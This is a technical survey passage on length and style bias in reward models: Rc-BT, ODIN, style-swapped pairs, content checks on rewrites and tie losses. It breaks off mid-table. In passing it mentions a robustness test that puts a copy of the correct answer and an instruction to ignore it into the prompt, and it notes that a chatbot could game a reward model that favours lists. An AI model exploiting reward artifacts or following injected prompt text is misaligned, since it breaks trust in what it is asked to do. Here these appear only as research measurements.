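The training set's design helps explain the results. The two responses in each pair are about the same length, so a length bonus cancels, like the style bonus in Crome's theorem. The set also contains no ordinary preference pairs to preserve the model's existing abilities. Retraining all of the model's weights on this data apparently erased the length preference along with whatever else had helped it on Chat. When Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, the model still picked the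 shorter response just 24.8% of the time, and its Chat score stayed at 73.2%.

### A better chatbot from a weak reward model

Kim and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small chatbot, also based on OpenLLaMA-3B. They tried two retrained reward models, the one above and one trained on the new pairs starting directly from OpenLLaMA-3B. The table gives win rates (%) on AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the reference except in the last column.

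| Reward model | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length | Length-controlled, Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting chatbot) | 16.97 | 25.71 | 2,061 | 1.72 |
| Original | 18.97 | 28.45 | 2,048 | 1.97 |
| Retrained, lower result | 36.06 | 30.69 | 1,072 | 6.16 |
| Retrained, higher result | 37.18 | 32.55 | 1,118 | 6.25 |
| ODIN | 12.19 | 11.34 | 1,026 | 0.89 |

The 37.18% is attributed to the retrained version of the existing reward model in the main text, but to the other one in an appendix. Either way, the length-controlled win rate almost doubled. The raw win rate rose by only two to four points, but the answers were about half as long.

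It is surprising that a reward model with chance-level accuracy on RewardBench improved a chatbot this much. The improvement may come mostly from length. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. Longer answers did better in that study, but a 3-billion-parameter chatbot that rambles might benefit from writing less. The chatbot's improvement is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can judge content.

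The chatbot trained with ODIN counts against this explanation, because its answers were just as short but won far less often. However, Kim and colleagues trained it with different software and settings, and it ended up worse than the chatbot they started from, so something else may have gone wrong.

Comparing answers of nearly equal length would help settle the question. Wu and colleagues did this for a reward model they had trained to score paraphrases consistently. They kept only cases where the answer it preferred and the one an ordinary reward model preferred differed in length by at most three tokens. The paraphrase-trained model's answer still won 52 to 58% of the time, but each comparison had only 100 to 250 cases, so the lower end of that range could be chance.

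The choice of reference model matters too. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from about 2% to about 6%, and the raw rate from 3.4% to 4.4%, while the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. These are gains among very weak chatbots, and the experiments don't show whether a capable reward model would keep its ability to judge content after the same training.

### Changing the prompt instead of the response

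In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build new preference pairs without rewriting responses. Each new pair has one response and two prompts, one of which adds a length limit that the response either meets or breaks. They posted the method in February 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has 120 words and the rejected response has 80. The new pairs might be:

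- **Chosen response:** It should score higher under the plain prompt than under the same prompt with "using 100 words or less", because it breaks the limit.
- **Rejected response:** It should score higher under the prompt with the limit than under the plain prompt, because it meets the limit.

Other pairs use a minimum ("or more") instead of a maximum. If x is the plain prompt, x₁ a version whose limit the chosen response breaks, and x₂ a version whose limit the rejected response meets, the added loss is

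−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where λ sets the relative weight of the two kinds of pair. They call this the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, or Rc-BT, and train on these pairs together with the original ones.

A program can count the words and add a sentence to the prompt, so no rewriter is needed. The response is identical on both sides, so there are no off-target changes and no rewriter's style to recognise. The label for the rejected response is partly a convention, because an 80-word answer isn't obviously better when the user asks for at most 100 words than when the user sets no limit.

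That convention is essential. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind of pair, the reward model did no better than chance at identifying which response met a limit, and it lost most or all of its gain in judging quality. With only the chosen responses, a model can fit every new pair by lowering all scores whenever the prompt mentions length. Cai and colleagues found that adding a limit did lower a response's score, even if the response met the limit. Including the rejected responses prevents this, because the limit has to raise their scores.

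Another shortcut remains because the chosen response always breaks its length limit and the rejected one always meets it. A model could learn that limits lower the scores of good responses and raise those of bad ones. Pairing every response with both a limit it meets and a limit it breaks would remove this pattern.

### Accuracy with length balanced

Cai and colleagues trained their models on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations ranked by people. The ordinary reward models' choices depended little on the prompt. When the researchers replaced it with a random one, the models still chose the same response in 85 to 90% of pairs.

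In the held-out data, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once with the chosen response shorter and once with it longer, so that length would not predict the choice. A model that used only length would score 50%. Twenty volunteers judged ten pairs each and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time.

A separate test used two versions of the same good response and set a limit that only one of them met. The table gives accuracy (%) for three of the models.

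| Model | Quality: ordinary | Quality: ODIN | Quality: Rc-BT | Limits: ordinary | Limits: Rc-BT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 60.75 | 63.56 | 71.47 | 51.77 | 84.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 59.31 | 67.55 | 73.07 | 52.88 | 92.31 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 55.59 | 60.90 | 72.44 | 49.04 | 93.27 |

Unlike the reward models of Kim and colleagues, these models became both less dependent on length and better at judging quality. The results on limits show that the shortcut based on good and bad responses can't be the whole explanation, because both responses in that test are equally good.

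The improvement in quality is harder to explain. A fixed bonus for length cancels in these pairs too, so training on them doesn't directly reduce it, and the original pairs still reward length. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise length explicitly stops a model from confusing it with quality. They did find that Rc-BT scores changed less than other models' scores when GPT-4o rewrote a response at three different lengths.

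Part of the gain may simply come from extra training on the original labels. One kind of pair raises the chosen response's score under the plain prompt, and the other lowers the rejected response's score under that prompt, so together they reinforce the original preference.

Length limits alone do not produce the gain. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also adds limits to prompts, but its method compares two responses and reverses the label when only the rejected one meets the limit. Cai and colleagues extended this method to minimum lengths and found that reward models learned the limits quickly without becoming much better at judging quality. A Llama-3.1-8B chatbot trained this way wrote 6.6 words on average under maximum limits that averaged 180 words, and it won 0.25% of comparisons with the chatbot it started from.

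Rc-BT's advantage was smaller with HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic, than with OpenAssistant. On the quality test, it gained 2.6 to 6.1 points over ordinary training with HH-RLHF, compared with 10.7 to 16.9 points for the same three models with OpenAssistant. The method also worked for format, using format requirements that a response either met or broke. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by three to seven points on a test that a program, rather than GPT-4o, had balanced for format.

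Cai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen chatbot with the 7-billion-parameter reward models. With Rc-BT, its answers beat those of the starting chatbot 49.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the ordinary reward model and 45.0% for ODIN. Its answers averaged 277 words with Rc-BT and 597 with the ordinary model. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to consider conciseness, so brevity itself may explain some of the higher win rate.

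### When length is part of the answer

When a user asks for a 50-word summary, length is part of the content, and the user will consider a 200-word summary worse however accurate it is. Kim and colleagues aim for a reward that barely depends on length, which would leave a reward model unable to penalize the longer summary. Rc-BT trains the reward model to use length when the prompt mentions it.

Most people don't state a length limit, even when they have a length in mind. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old usually calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They labelled their test pairs "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" according to the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives results (%) for reward models built on Vicuna-7B.

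| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 64.2 | 19.5 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 46.6 | 30.5 |

Balancing the data or using ODIN reduced errors on length-neutral pairs but more than doubled them on length-sensitive ones, and overall accuracy fell. A test like Kim and colleagues', which used only votes for shorter responses, would have shown the improvement but not the increase in errors on length-sensitive pairs.

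The adaptive model is Bu and colleagues' own. It gives each response a quality score and a length score, then uses the prompt to decide how much length should count:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + weight(x) × length score(x, y).

In reinforcement learning, the resulting chatbot beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%. Its answers had an average length of 228, compared with 261 for the other chatbot. ODIN's chatbot won 28% and lost 31%.

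This method doesn't need a rewriter or an explicit length limit in the prompt, but it learns how much weight to give length from the same preference labels that caused the bias. If annotators overrate long answers to some kinds of question, the model will learn to give length too much weight on those questions. The way the test pairs are divided has a similar weakness, because a longer response may have won for reasons unrelated to how long an answer the question needed.

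## Checking that a rewrite keeps the content, 2025 to 2026

A style-swapped pair is valid only if the rewriter changes the style without changing the content. If the content changes too, a tie label is false, and the reward model learns from it to ignore a difference that matters.

Suppose a response says that an adult can take up to eight tablets of a painkiller a day, and a separate sentence warns that people with liver disease should take fewer. A rewriter asked for a shorter version might drop the warning, and one asked for a friendlier version might suggest "a couple every four hours", which comes to twelve a day. Turning an explanation of leap years into three bullets can keep every fact but lose the word "so", which showed how the facts were connected.

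Let g be the complete response's score minus the score of the version without the warning. If the pair is falsely labelled a tie, the loss is −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g), and training shrinks the lead with a gradient of size σ(g) − 0.5. At a lead of two points, that gradient is 0.38, while a correctly labelled pair widens the lead with a gradient of only 0.12, so one false tie cancels about three correct labels. If half of the training comparisons that depend on such a warning are false ties, the loss is lowest when the complete response leads by 1.10 points, which gives it only a 75% chance of winning.

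Content changes do less harm to other labels. In a flipped pair, the rewritten response is already the rejected one, so dropping a warning only makes the label more accurate. However, the model can then rank the pair by content and learns less about style. Ties under an irrelevant prompt, which RRM and Crome rely on, also stay accurate because neither version answers the prompt. False ties are mainly a problem when both versions appear under the original prompt. Srivastava and colleagues tried such ties with paraphrased answers and warn that a paraphrase can inadvertently change the content.

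### What each check can detect

| Check | How it works | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding similarity | Turns each version into a vector and compares the directions | A changed word or number in a long text |
| Trained classifier | Learns from pairs labelled "same meaning" or "different meaning" | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Entailment in both directions | Tests whether each version implies the other | Lost reasoning, and small changes in a long text |
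| Claim comparison | Splits both versions into short statements and matches them | The order of claims and the links between them |
| Exact matching | Compares numbers, equations or code with a program | Changes in wording |
| Language-model judge | Reads both versions and looks for changes | Errors that the judge and the rewriter both overlook |
| Human audit | Has people read a sample | Rare errors, if the sample is small |

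### Similarity scores and trained classifiers

Wu and colleagues used embedding similarity to check three of the transformations in reWordBench: translating text into Spanish and back five times, converting it to speech and back, and deleting a random word. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and the result, and tried again if a result scored lower. For paraphrases by Llama-3-70B, they relied on small-scale manual checks.

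A threshold of 0.7 is loose for long responses. As a simplification, suppose that a response's vector is the average of 20 sentence vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Replacing one sentence with an unrelated one leaves a similarity of 19/20, or 0.95, so a rewriter could replace six sentences and still score 0.7. Real sentences in one response share a topic, which would make the score even less sensitive. Deleting the word "not" from a safety instruction would barely change the score.

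The threshold may still suit a benchmark, since Wu and colleagues mainly needed the better response to remain better after both had changed. A tie label has a stricter requirement, that the two versions be equally good.

Similarity scores can also reject good rewrites, since a large change of style lowers the score even if the content survives. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, note that such metrics aren't designed to distinguish a change of style from a change of content, although they correlated reasonably well with human judgments on existing test sets. After comparing eight metrics on those sets and on a new one better suited to the question, they concluded that a content check must account for the intended style change. For example, a judge told that the task was to remove jargon can accept plainer words and still flag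 a missing dose.

A classifier could in principle learn this distinction, but only from suitable examples. Kim and colleagues used a trained classifier to filter their 945,000 rewrites. It rejected less than 0.5% of the rewrites meant to preserve content and about 1% of those meant to change it. These low rates could mean that the rewriter made few mistakes or that the classifier missed most of them. For example, a classifier would reject 0.4% of rewrites if 0.4% were faulty and it caught them all, or if 10% were faulty and it caught one in 25.

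The way the classifier was trained makes its check more likely to be weak. A pair was labelled "equivalent" if GPT-4o-mini had been told to preserve the content, and "different" if it had been told to change the content. Nobody judged whether the meaning had changed, so a rewrite that was meant to preserve the content counted as equivalent even if it had lost a fact by accident. The classifier then filtered the same collection of pairs it had been trained on.

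The classifier may not have needed to compare meanings, because length alone would separate most of the pairs. The content-preserving rewrites differed in length from their originals, while the content-changing ones stayed in the same length bin. The classifier's input was also limited to 512 tokens for each prompt and pair of responses, so it included only part of the longer ones. One of the paper's examples of a content-preserving rewrite describes a singer as "prolific", where the original says only that he is still active.

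### Entailment, claims and exact matches

An entailment test checks whether one text implies another, as in the inference task of Kaushik and colleagues. The rewriter has added or altered something if the original doesn't entail the rewrite, and has left something out if the rewrite doesn't entail the original. The response about painkillers entails its shortened version without the warning, so testing only whether the original entails the rewrite would not detect the omission.

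*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined an entailment filter with several language-model judges and kept a paraphrase only if all the judges rated it equivalent. Five annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs from four datasets. They agreed with the filter on more than 92% of the pairs in every dataset, and on at least 95% in three of them. The pairs were benchmark questions, mostly much shorter than a chatbot's answer. For a long response, a developer could check each sentence against the whole of the other version.

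Claim comparison splits both versions into separate statements and matches them to find what the rewrite dropped or added. A developer can then count how often a request for brevity removes a warning. But claim comparison would pass the three leap-year bullets, because every fact in them has a match.

Exact matching takes little compute and is reliable for the items it can check. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) applied it to rewritten paragraphs from machine-learning papers. A program extracts the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables from both versions and compares the two collections. It rejected 9.1% of 4,712 rewritten paragraphs, even though the rewriter had instructions to keep all of these items exactly.

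Comparing the numbers in the original and the rewrite can miss two that have swapped places, and a program that looks for digits won't detect quantities written as words, such as "a couple every four hours". For code, a developer can run both versions on the same tests, so the text can differ as long as the program behaves the same way.

### Error rates in long documents

Yang and Wang studied whether different models that predict a paper's acceptance reward the same edits, so they needed rewrites that changed only a paper's presentation. GPT-6-Luna wrote the edits. GPT-6.1-Sol judged whether each one preserved the paper's claims, their strength and their attribution, and Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a tenth of the judgments.

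The first attempt used whole papers, and none of the 28 rewrites passed. The rewriter changed hedges and claims of novelty, or presented an aim as an achievement. The next attempt used single paragraphs. The experiment also included two kinds of deletion, one of a result supporting the paper's claims and one of background of similar length.

| Edit | Number proposed | Passed exact matching (%) | Also passed the judge (%) |
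| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten paragraph | 4,712 | 90.9 | 70.5 |
| One result removed | 198 | 98.5 | 51.5 |
| Background removed | 198 | 98.5 | 92.9 |

Exact matching alone would have passed about two-thirds of the rewritten paragraphs that the two checks together rejected. Longer responses are also more likely to fail. If three in four paragraphs pass and their errors are independent, a four-paragraph response has a 32% chance of passing as a whole.

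Rewrites of ordinary chatbot answers may preserve content better than Yang and Wang's results suggest, because their standard was strict and required every "may" and "significantly" to stay. They also asked for paragraphs that reviewers would find more convincing, which invites overstatement in a way that a request for bullet points does not.

Some of the rejections were probably unnecessary. The two judges agreed on 86.6% of 1,323 items and disagreed on about 177. The first judge accepted an edit that the second rejected in only 30 of these cases. In the other 147 or so, the first judge rejected an edit that the second accepted. These cases make up nearly half of the first judge's 321 rejections in the sample. The judges mostly agreed on which edits were safe, but the rejection rate would have been much lower using the second judge's decisions.

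One author then examined the 30 edits that only the first judge had accepted, and found 13 invalid and one uncertain. Of the 13, five changed a claim, three changed a claim's strength, four were incoherent and one deleted the wrong amount. Comparing the first judge with one from another company can therefore reveal real mistakes, but not mistakes that both judges miss.

The same author audited 99 accepted items without seeing the judges' verdicts. All 20 rewritten paragraphs were valid, as were all 59 papers that combined several edits. Of the 20 papers with a result removed, six were invalid. All six had become incoherent, with faults such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that was no longer correct, and two had also lost more than one result. Content-degrading pairs can have the same fault, which could let a reward model identify the worse response from an empty heading without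 detecting the missing evidence.

*CHASE* (2026), a study of content that language models repeatedly rewrite to rank higher, also audited rewrites that had already passed its pipeline's own checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 3,472 rewrites by a GPT model and passed 93.0% of them. It found unsupported facts in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. The audit didn't look for dropped caveats or overstated claims, so the full error rate could be higher than 7%.

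Model judges can also be more lenient than people. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) paraphrased strings of about 40 to 55 words. People rated 56 of 60 pairs equivalent and found a minor difference in the other four, or 6.7%. GPT-4.1 rated 569 of 570 pairs equivalent. The leniency matters little for that study because people found no material differences. But a small loss in one pair out of 15 could affect a reward model trained on thousands of ties.

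### A filter that keeps the bad pairs

RRM and Crome share a filter that keeps a tie only if an ordinary reward model gives one response about a 70% or higher chance of being preferred, which requires a reward score lead of 0.85 points. The filter is meant to find ties on which the model shows a style bias. But if a rewrite drops a warning about liver disease, a good reward model will also prefer the version that kept it. The filter would keep that pair too, and training on it as a tie would teach the model to ignore the missing warning.

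Suppose that 5% of tie pairs are false ties, meaning that their content differs, and that the filter keeps 80% of these and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, the filter keeps 40 of the 50 false ties and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so false ties make up 40/230, or 17%, of what remains.

The filter multiplies the odds of a false tie by the ratio of the two rates, which is four in this example. If 1% of the pairs were false ties before filtering, about 4% would be afterwards, and 10% would become 31%. A more accurate first model makes this worse, because it detects more of the content changes and has less style bias for the filter to find.

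False ties also have a disproportionate influence on training. If the average score gap is two points for false ties and one point for sound ones, the loss gradients on those gaps have magnitudes of 0.38 and 0.23. The false ties are 17% of the pairs but then contribute about 26% of the total gradient magnitude at the start of training.

The rates of 80% and 20% are assumptions, but a developer could measure the real ones by auditing some of the pairs the filter keeps and some it discards. Even if a content check before filtering removed half of the false ties and none of the sound ones, false ties would still make up 9.5% of the filtered set, nearly twice the original 5%. An error rate measured before the filter will therefore understate the rate in the training data.

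Kim and colleagues' practice of keeping only the length-changing rewrites that reversed the reference model's choice can concentrate faulty rewrites in the same way.

### Free rewriting and fixed rules

A developer can avoid some of these errors by using fixed rules instead of a rewriter. Wu and colleagues distinguish template-based edits, which preserve meaning by construction, from paraphrases and other naturalistic edits, which may not. For example, their templates put ten quotation marks on each side of a response or add spaces around its punctuation. For Python answers, a program shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces without changing what the code does.

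Even a rule-based edit may preserve the content only on certain data. One reWordBench edit adds the wrong program after the right one. This is harmless only because every Python answer in RewardBench ends with a return statement, so the added code never runs.

The rules most useful for training are also less certain to preserve content. In DynaCF, for example, Liu, Miao and colleagues edit responses with programs that remove list numbering and replace confident phrases with neutral ones. Removing the numbers from a recipe makes "repeat step 2" meaningless, and toning down a confident phrase can change the strength of a claim, which was one of the errors Yang and Wang's judges looked for. The rules for code keep warnings and notes about edge cases but remove unsupported claims about efficiency, which the user may have asked about.

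An edited chat response has to share only 55% of its tokens with the original, so a long response could lose its only warning and still pass. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may occasionally alter useful information, but they do not report how many edits failed the checks or how many accepted edits were faulty.

Rules are safest for typographic changes such as removing bold type, because they leave the words unchanged. Changing the tone or giving a fuller explanation requires a rewriter. Yang and Wang let a rewriter polish any paragraph of a paper, then limited damage to the content by checking each changed paragraph separately and restoring the original wherever a check failed. About three-quarters of the 4,616 changed paragraphs passed.

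The drawback for style-swapped pairs is that a response may end up partly in the old style. Checking paragraphs separately can also miss problems in how they fit together. When Yang and Wang combined edits that had already passed, the judge read the whole paper and rejected 25 of 708 combinations.

### What a dataset should report

The rejection rate is the easiest figure to report, but it needs to come with a description of the check. Kim and colleagues rejected about 1% or fewer of their rewrites, and Yang and Wang rejected about 30%. The two checks differed so much that these rates don't show which rewriter was more faithful. A developer can learn more about a check by planting known errors, such as a missing caveat or a changed dose, and counting how many it catches. Yang and Wang ran such a test, but they note that none of their checks estimates how many natural errors get through.

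People should also audit a dataset's error rate by reading a random sample of the pairs left after every filter. If they find no errors in n pairs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Yang and Wang's 20 valid paragraphs are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, and their 59 valid combinations with one of up to 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 pairs without an error. More than one person should read the sample, because a single reader's mistakes would go unnoticed.

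Developers should also break down the error rate by attribute, since shortening a response is more likely to change its content than removing bold type is. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, reports its audit by type of edit. A language model scored about 50 examples of each type from 1 to 5 for equivalence. Descriptions of a tool's parameters were the hardest to paraphrase because they are short and dense. In one case "standard deviation" became "variance measure", which is a different quantity. No parameter description scored 2 or lower, so a developer who counted only the low scores would have found no errors among them.

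Yang and Wang audited 20 rewritten paragraphs and 20 removals and found error rates of zero and 30%. Pooling the two groups would give 15% and obscure this difference.

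## Labelling style-only pairs, 2025 to 2026

After checking that two responses differ only in style, a developer must decide what the reward model should learn from the pair. Suppose one response gives the leap-year answer as a plain sentence and the other gives it as three bullets. The developer can label the pair a tie, or give it a soft label, which is a target probability, such as 65%, that the bulleted version wins. They can also name a winner, usually the plain version, which makes a flipped pair. Or they can leave the pair unlabelled and use it only to measure how much the model relies on bullets.

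### One loss, three labels

Let d be the bulleted version's score minus the plain version's. The tie loss is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

In a pairwise reward model, a tie label is a target of 50% for each answer. The resulting loss is the same as for two annotators who disagree, with half weight on each vote. If a developer's training code accepts only winners and losers, including the pair twice with opposite labels has the same effect.

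The tie loss is lowest when the gap d is 0, where it equals 0.69, and its gradient is σ(d) − ½. Near zero, the loss rises by about d²/8, so a gap of half a point adds only 0.03, while a gap of two points adds 0.43. For large gaps, the loss rises by about 0.5 for each extra point of gap, and the gradient never exceeds ½ in size.

Srivastava and colleagues train Crome with this loss, but both versions of their paper print the tie term with the wrong sign. Minimising the printed formula would push tied scores apart without limit. They describe the term as bringing the scores together, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. The correct total is the preference loss plus λ times the tie loss above, and they set λ to 1.

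A soft label p replaces the two equal votes with unequal ones:

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The gradient is now σ(d) − p, which is zero at d = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.655, the scores settle 0.64 points apart. A tie is the case p = 0.5. A preference label is the case p = 1 or p = 0, where the gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

The table lists the gradient for several values of d. Training lowers the bulleted version's score relative to the plain version's when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

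| Lead of the bulleted version | Tie (p = 0.5) | Soft label (p = 0.655) | Flipped pair (p = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −0.38 | −0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In the first row, the model already scores the bulleted version two points too low. A tie label or a soft label would correct this, while a flipped pair makes it slightly worse.

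### How many pairs it takes

The number of pairs a developer needs also depends on the label. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether a response has bullets, and the bulleted response wins 60% of the ordinary pairs. The table shows the loss-minimising bonus for bullets after the developer adds style-swapped pairs of one kind.

| Added pairs per ordinary pair | Bonus with ties | Bonus with flipped pairs |
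| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.85 |

Ties can't turn a style bonus into a penalty, but they reduce it slowly and never remove it completely while the ordinary pairs still reward the style. Adding one flipped pair for every five ordinary pairs removes the bonus, and adding more creates a penalty. The exact ratio will differ in a real model, which can rank some flipped pairs by content, but the same arithmetic explains how Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected for lists.

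Giving the ties more weight in the loss has the same effect as adding more of them. With λ = 5, one tie per ordinary pair would reduce the bonus to 0.07.

### Where a soft label comes from

The usefulness of a soft label depends on the value of p. Ordinary preference data is a poor source for p because its preference rates also reflect differences in content. This applies to the 65.5% rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structured responses in the Skywork collection. In a model that detects only lists, a soft label of 0.655 would produce exactly the same bonus as the ordinary pairs, reinforcing the artifact instead of correcting it.

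Votes on controlled pairs are a better source of labels. In the same study, people preferred lists about 90% of the time, longer answers 33.7% and jargon 20.9%. Used as soft labels, these rates would give lists a lead of about 2.2 points, longer answers a deficit of 0.68 and jargon a deficit of 1.33. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the votes only to evaluate reward models and did not test whether such labels would work in training.

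A soft label sets the size of the gap between the two versions' scores, not how often the model ranks a style first. A model that fitted p = 0.655 exactly on every pair would score the bulleted version 0.64 points higher each time, so it would always rank that version first. People pick the bulleted version 65.5% of the time partly because bullets suit some questions and not others. To learn which questions, the model needs a separate label for each pair, based on votes for that pair.

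Developers can use several people's votes on a pair instead of a fractional label. Including each vote as an ordinary preference label gives the same average gradient as a soft label equal to the vote share. The votes will be noisy, since three people can produce only four vote shares, but a reward model can average out some of that noise across similar prompts.

Even an accurate soft label can cause problems in reinforcement learning. If the reward model adds 2.2 points for a list regardless of the prompt, a chatbot can raise its reward by writing every answer as a list. A developer who expects this may label the pair a tie even when people prefer one style, in line with Zhang and colleagues' 50% standard.

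### Ties as a third outcome

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so a tie label means that each response has an even chance of winning. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the formula to include a tie as a third outcome. If the first response scores d higher than the second, the first wins with probability σ(d − log k), the second wins with probability σ(−d − log k), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant k is greater than 1, and a larger k makes ties more likely. With k = 5, two responses with equal scores tie 67% of the time and each wins 17% of the time.

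*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a loss of this kind, with k = 5, to train a reward model for generated video. It reports that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable reward gaps between tied videos, while the loss with ties brings those gaps close to zero and keeps large gaps where one video is clearly better. The plain loss uses only pairs with a winner, so some of the improvement may come from adding tied pairs to the training data, which the simpler tie loss also allows.

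The two losses are similar for tied pairs. When the gap d is near zero, the gradient is about 0.28d with k = 5 and 0.25d with the simpler loss. At a gap of two points, the gradients are 0.57 and 0.38. The losses differ more on ordinary pairs, because with k = 5 the better response must lead by log 5, or 1.6 points, before the formula gives it a 50% chance of winning. Training therefore separates clear winners from losers more widely, which helps if a developer wants to read a small gap as "about equal".

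*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model, argues that leaving them out biases estimates of preference strength, and proposes a correction. Its experiments had no preference data with ties marked by people, because such data are expensive to collect. Style-swapped pairs avoid this expense because the developer supplies the label, but the label is only as reliable as the rewrite.

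### A weak tie and a strong one

In March 2025, Wu and colleagues, who made reWordBench, compared two ways of training reward models on paraphrases. Their models learn from ratings instead of pairs. They train on HelpSteer2, a set of responses rated by people, and learn to predict each response's rating s by minimising the squared error. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased each response y as ỹ. In early tests, paraphrasing the prompts too had worked less well.

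The first method treats the paraphrase as extra data with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

The second leaves the paraphrase unrated and penalises any difference between the two scores:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², with α = 10.

The two methods are more alike than they look. If m is the average of the two scores, the first loss equals

2(m − s)² + ½(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

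Extra data therefore already carry a penalty on the score difference, with a weight of ½ instead of 10. Both methods treat the two versions as equally good, so the experiment compares a weak penalty with a much stronger one and doesn't test labelling one version as better.

The table gives accuracy (%) on original RewardBench items, then on altered ones.

| RewardBench section | Standard training | Extra data | Penalty |
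| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, altering the items lowered accuracy by 16.6 points for the standard model, 12.9 for the model with extra data and 8.7 for the model with the penalty. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halved the drop, but about half of that improvement came from accuracy on the original items falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. On Safety, the penalty reduced the drop but lowered accuracy on both original and altered items. Averaged over the four sections, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on original items and raised it by 2.2 on altered ones.

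Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered items is the better guide, because a model can do well on the originals by exploiting artifacts. That is reasonable for the maths items, where the formatting gives away the answer. Yet Reasoning, the section with those items, lost only 1.7 points on the original items, while Safety lost 5.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did poorly because HelpSteer2 has no safety-specific examples. The drop on original items may therefore reflect some loss of real ability as well as less exploitation of artifacts.

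Training on paraphrases sometimes helped more with other alterations than with paraphrased items. With the penalty, the drop from paraphrasing fell from 11.8 to 3.9 points on Safety, but it barely changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The drop from all other alterations fell in every section, for example from 17.1 to 8.9 points on Chat Hard and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Increasing α also helped with a very different alteration, where the prompt begins with a copy of the correct response and an instruction to ignore it.

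Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalises well. A possible reason is that the penalty makes scores less sensitive to any change in wording. That would help with stray quotation marks and typos. It would hurt when a small change in wording makes an answer wrong, which could explain some of the lost accuracy on the original items.

A strong squared penalty also makes faulty rewrites more harmful, because its gradient keeps growing with the gap, whereas the tie loss's gradient levels off at ½. If a paraphrase drops a warning and the model rightly scores it two points lower, the penalty is ten times the loss for a two-point error in predicting a rating. Wu and colleagues' small manual checks can't show how often this happened.

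They also used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each prompt from RewardBench and UltraFeedback, and in some cases trained a chatbot on the chosen answers. The model with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, judged the comparisons. They didn't run this test for the model with extra data, so it is unknown whether the stronger penalty also leads to better chatbot answers than the weaker one.

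### Three ways to make a tie

Srivastava and colleagues kept the label the same and varied how they made the tied pairs. They added three kinds to Crome's content-degrading and content-improving pairs:

- **Unrelated prompt:** Two answers to one question appear under another question. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about the serial-port standards RS232 and RS485.
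- **Paraphrase:** An answer and its paraphrase appear under the original question.
- **Matched content:** The rewriter gives the losing answer the content of the winning one but keeps the loser's style. Another form starts with an answer that the rewriter had made worse, repairs the damage, and ties the result with the original.

The table shows each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

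| Ties added | RewardBench | Chat Hard only | Reasoning only | reWordBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
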